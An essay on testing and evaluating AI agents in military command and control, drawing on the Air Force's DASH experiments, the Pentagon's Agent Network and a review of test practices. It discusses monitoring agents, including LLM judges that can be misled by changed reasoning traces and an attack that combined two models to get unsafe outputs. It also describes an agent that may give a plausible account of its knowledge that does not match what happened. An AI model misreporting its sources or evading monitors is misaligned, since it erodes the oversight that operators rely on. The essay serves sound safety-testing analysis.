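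An officer might ask an agent how to protect a damaged ship. The agent could look up which aircraft are nearby, have a second agent work out their fuel, and return three plans. The officer sees the plans, but the agents could have made a mistake at any step. If each of 20 steps is right 98% of the time and one mistake spoils the result, the whole chain is right only 67% of the time. A good agent will repair some of its mistakes, so testers can't predict its success from the accuracy of individual steps.

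### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the U.S. Air Force ran three short experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Developers built software tools within about two weeks, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a command post, tried them in simulated combat.

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) is the Air Force's own account of the April experiment. Five teams of developers built tools that proposed battlefield actions, such as an attack, rescue or resupply. American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario without the tools, then a similar one with them, and made decisions seven times faster on average with the tools. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions as the people had alone, with errors "on par with human error".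 Some of the gain may have come from practice, because everyone used the tools second. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the software included agents that start tasks without waiting for a prompt.

In the second experiment, held that summer, seven teams built tools for matching weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that staff working without AI produced three options in about 16 minutes, while the AI produced ten in about eight seconds. But some of the AI's options would not have worked, and the errors were subtle. Major General Robert Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without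 allowing for cloud.

Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people overall. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90%. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person reviewing all of one tool's solutions in the same hour would have had less than 0.6 seconds for each.

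An officer needs only one good plan, so the tool's speed can still help, but the benefit depends on how many of its errors the officer catches. Suppose 30% of the tool's plans are wrong, and the officer takes the first one that passes a check. If the check catches every error and passes every good plan, the officer will usually need to check only one or two plans. If it catches only half the errors, about 18% of the chosen plans will be wrong, compared with 30% without a check.

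In September, American, Canadian and British operators worked with seven teams' tools on longer plans, called courses of action. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid.

In *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, told Breaking Defense that the comparison should be treated with caution. The organizers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training, and one operator, an airman, had two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. The company behind the best tool had reworked the briefing material so that its software could read it. None of the six companies' tools was ready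 for operational use. People had to announce weather effects because the simulation couldn't fully include them. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that the tools had stopped making errors like choosing an infrared weapon in cloud.

None of these accounts includes figures on how often battle managers chose a wrong option or turned down a right one. Air Force researchers collected data on performance, workload and teamwork in the second experiment, so unpublished figures may exist. Assessors had already judged which options were valid, so a log of the battle managers' choices would have given them most of the data they needed to measure reliance.

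For the third experiment, Henley reports instead that operators' trust rose. One lieutenant trusted the AI more after finding that some outputs were "about 80% solutions". That trust was well calibrated if the lieutenant kept checking for what was wrong or missing. The operators themselves wrote valid plans less than half the time, so they may also have trouble spotting invalid ones, although checking a plan is often easier than writing one.

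Another DASH experiment followed in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that software showed operators and developers measurements of each trial as it ran, but gives no figures for errors or reliance. Ohlund wants future experiments to present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would be more realistic but harder to score.

### Agent Network

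On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a project for using agents in real operations. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners in the project, which builds on work by Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. The agents will not select or strike targets on their own.

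The Department of War promised both "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" and "aggressive timelines". It didn't say what the tests would measure or whether they would cover commanders' reliance on the options. The involvement of leading AI companies suggests that the agents run on language models. If so, the Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI does not apply to them. Testers could still evaluate the agents with typical users under the department's general test policy, but they wouldn't have to meet the manual's specific requirements about the user.

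Leaving every decision to a commander is a weaker safeguard when agents choose what the commander sees. Even a commander who can reject any option can't consider a good one that the agents left out, so a test would also need cases where the agents' output is missing something important.

The department does not appear to have published any test results since. Cameron Stanley, whose office leads the project, spoke at a conference in September. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports his remarks on Maven's speed and another official's remarks on its growth to more than 100,000 users. The article gives no results for Agent Network.

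An intelligence security official outside the project told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge across the department (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026). The Pentagon's digital and AI office reported that personnel had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in six months on GenAI.mil, a general-purpose platform (CDAO, 2026). Most of these probably do office work, but even a small share in operational roles would be a lot to test.

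### What testers assume about a system

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether existing test methods could support promises like the Pentagon's. They screened 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 test practices. They identified eight assumptions that these practices make about the system, sorted them into four groups, and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

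| Group | What testers assume |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort the system's behavior into classes and test a sample from each |
| | They can specify its inputs in advance |
| | The tools and other systems it connects to will stay within a known set |
| Stability | Repeated trials under the same conditions are independent samples of a stable process |
| | Results stay valid until someone declares a change to the system |
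| | Its objective stays the same |
| Composability | The behavior of tested parts is a reliable guide to how they behave together |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to stop it |

To illustrate specifiability, suppose an agent moves a maintenance unit from one support area to another, then reassigns the unit protecting the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts actions by type would count both as unit transfers and might test only the harmless one.

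A planning agent is unstable if it gives two staffs different plans from the same information. A small difference in an early step changes every later step, so one successful trial is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

Composability could fail when three agents separately plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan may be sound on its own, but the plans may assume that the same forces are in different places. Staff officers might have noticed the conflict while coordinating the plans themselves. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two language models and got unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. The experiment didn't involve a command post, but it shows that combining models can produce unsafe results even when each model is safe alone.

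An agent is harder to supervise when it proposes new tasks for units as fast as their reports arrive. Reports arrive fastest when the fighting is heaviest, so the officer then has the least time to review each proposal.

Richard and colleagues assess possible remedies for problems with specifiability, stability and composability, but leave supervisability, which they identify as the largest gap, for later research. One reason is that supervisability depends on the operator and system together, so measuring it requires experiments with people, which their collection of test practices didn't cover. The other is that testers can judge reliance only against a defined performance baseline. If an agent's success rate moves between 60% and 95% from week to week, any fixed level of trust will soon be too high or too low.

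Testers therefore need to measure the agent's normal variation first. They can run it many times on the same task, with the same software and starting memory, and record how much the results differ. They can start studying how officers rely on the agent before they understand how it changes over months. For this, they could save a copy of the agent with its memory, measure how officers rely on that copy, and claim the result only for that copy.

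Richard and colleagues reviewed documents and did not test any agents. They acknowledge that classified programs or informal practice may already fill some of the gaps. Their evidence supports a conclusion about published test methods but can't show how often agents would fail in these ways in a real headquarters.

### An inference carried from watch to watch

Test results can go out of date even when nobody changes the software, as one of the review's examples shows. An agent maintains a shared picture of the ships and aircraft around a group of warships. When the watch changes, the new officer inherits that picture along with the agent's own inferences, which the agent does not distinguish from what the sensors observed.

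Suppose the agent detects a slow vessel near a fishing ground on the first watch and infers that it is a trawler. On the second watch, the officer sees the label "trawler" and reasonably assumes that somebody identified the vessel. The agent treats the identification as settled and doesn't request another sensor reading. On the third watch, the agent labels two more vessels as trawlers because they are traveling with the first.

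The agent now behaves differently than it did when it passed the test, but its version number is the same. Current practice calls for a retest after a declared change, but in this case there is no update to declare. Retraining a dogfighting agent, by contrast, produces a new version that testers can compare with the old one.

The effect on calibration could be large. Suppose labels based on direct observation are right 98% of the time, and labels based on earlier inferences are right 70% of the time. If inferences account for 10% of the labels during the test, the agent's accuracy is 95%. If they account for 40% after a week at sea, its accuracy is 87%. An officer who still expects the accuracy measured in the test would then trust the agent too much.

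Freezing the agent's memory would restore the system that testers approved, but it would remove the continuity that made the agent useful. It might be better to store and display the source of each item in memory, so that officers know which labels to check. Richard and colleagues found that developers rarely record these sources.

Correcting the memory is also difficult. If a helicopter crew reports that the first "trawler" is a patrol boat, the agent has to correct that entry and recheck the two labels that depended on it. The review cites research in which agents kept outdated memories alongside updated ones and couldn't determine which to use.

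People also pass on beliefs as facts, as the Gettysburg's crew may have done with the belief that their IFF was working. But an officer taking over a watch can ask a colleague how they know something. If the system kept no record, an agent built on a language model may answer the same question with a plausible account that doesn't match what happened.

Testers could look for this problem before fielding by letting the agent build up a memory over several simulated watches, then running the same scenarios with that memory and with an empty one. If the results differ by more than the agent's normal variation, the memory is the likely cause. Testers could also plant a wrong inference on the first watch and see whether the officer on the third watch catches it.

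### What a rising approval rate can mean

Commanders might try to monitor reliance by counting how many of an agent's recommendations officers approve. Richard and colleagues point out that this number rises both when the agent improves and when approval becomes routine. In the invented figures below, an agent makes 1,000 recommendations a month.

| | First month | Later, with a better agent | Later, with less attentive officers |
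|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations approved | 760 of 800 | 893 of 940 | 785 of 800 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 40 of 200 | 12 of 60 | 120 of 200 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

The approval rate rises by the same amount in both cases. The number of wrong recommendations that officers approve falls from 40 to 12 with the better agent, but rises from 40 to 120 with less attentive officers.

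Richard and colleagues recommend recording officers' rejections and the reasons for them. Counting the rejections isn't enough, because officers reject 95 recommendations in each of the later cases. Checking whether the rejections were justified could even mislead a reviewer. The less attentive officers are right in 80 of their 95 rejections and the attentive ones in only 48, because the attentive officers have a better agent, which makes fewer errors for them to reject.

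The recorded reasons can be more useful. An officer who writes that a unit lacks fuel according to the latest logistics report has evidently checked something, while "unsuitable" reveals very little. If specific reasons become rare as the approval rate rises, the officers may be paying less attention. Reviewers should also examine a random sample of approvals. In 100 approvals, they would expect about one error if the agent is better and 13 if the officers are less attentive.

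Testers can measure attention more directly by deliberately inserting wrong recommendations, called seeded errors. The attentive officers in the table catch 80% of wrong recommendations, and the less attentive ones catch 40%. If testers insert 20 independent errors, the attentive group has a 97% chance of catching at least 13, and the other group has a 2% chance. These figures assume that seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and that assumption is a common weakness of the method.

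An agent with memory may also store a seeded error and base later recommendations on it. Testers can avoid this by changing only what appears on the officer's screen, or by restoring the memory afterward. In a working headquarters, they would also have to keep a false order from reaching a unit if the officer approved it.

The review recommends a different kind of seeding, in which testers insert faults into the messages between agents to see how the faults spread. Testers could also check whether officers catch the faulty recommendation that results. Such errors might be more realistic than ones testers invent, since the agents would have turned the original fault into a plausible plan.

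### Narrower approvals with expiry conditions

Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can't currently support a broad claim that an agent works safely in command and control, but might support narrower ones. A program could approve an agent for a "mission envelope", a specified role under stated conditions. Developers of driverless cars similarly define the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may operate. For the naval agent, the envelope might be one sea area, a fixed list of sensors and three days of memory. Software rules could also block certain actions, such as reassigning a unit that is protecting an attack, until an officer authorizes them.

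Limiting the agent to a narrow set of conditions would give officers less to learn about when to trust it. But war is harder to describe in advance than driving, partly because an enemy will look for conditions that the testers left out.

The review also proposes that test evidence should expire under set conditions and that a named owner should be responsible for responding when it does. If testers tried the naval agent with up to three days of memory, their results would lapse on the fourth day. They might lapse sooner if the agent gained a new tool or began working with another agent. The owner would have to arrange a retest, reset the memory or withdraw the agent, and would need real authority to do so. Patriot's evaluator lacked such authority when it found problems with crew training.

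Staged fielding lets a program gather evidence in service while limiting the harm from mistakes. The program might first run the agent alongside a headquarters staff who can't see its recommendations, then let one headquarters use them, and expand only if the results meet limits set beforehand. Testers can measure the agent's performance during the first stage, but they can't measure how much officers rely on it until the officers see its recommendations.

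Once the agent is in service, software would monitor it for changes in behavior. The software can compare the agent's actions with the normal variation that testers measured, or give the same inputs to a frozen copy of the agent and check whether the two act differently. A monitor that continually updates its baseline may miss slow drift, so Richard and colleagues recommend pairing it with a fixed reference.

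Programs could use another language model as the monitor, but in one benchmark the review cites, no model did well as a judge on every type of task. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. All these monitors check only the agent, so to monitor how much staff rely on it as well, a headquarters would have to keep sampling their approvals and inserting errors.

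Testing 20 scenarios with five different memories, 30 times each, would take 3,000 runs. Computers could do most of these without people, although a senior Pentagon official quoted by Harper called secure computing power one of the department's biggest challenges. If officers took part in every run for 10 minutes, the test would use 500 hours of their time. Testers could save most of that time by showing officers only a selection of the runs.

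Supporters of faster adoption might also object to the delay. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* quotes Hegseth as promising to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to military AI. If test evidence expired during a battle, a commander might have to give up a useful agent and return to slower planning. The third DASH experiment suggests that the plans could also be worse, at least for unfamiliar problems. Instead of being switched off, the agent could keep reporting what sensors observe but stop making recommendations, or it could continue making recommendations that a second officer must approve.

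Feasibility is the most serious objection. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how large a change in behavior should trigger a retest. A threshold set too low could cause constant retesting, and one set too high could miss a dangerous change. Many of the proposed methods come from preprints, and researchers have not validated them in command and control.

The official who spoke to Defense One thought governing all of the department's agents would be nearly impossible. The Pentagon could reserve the full process for agents that influence targeting or the movement of forces, and apply lighter checks to those that draft memos. But it would need to know which agents feed into which decisions, and that would be hard to track if agents can add new tools and pass work to one another.
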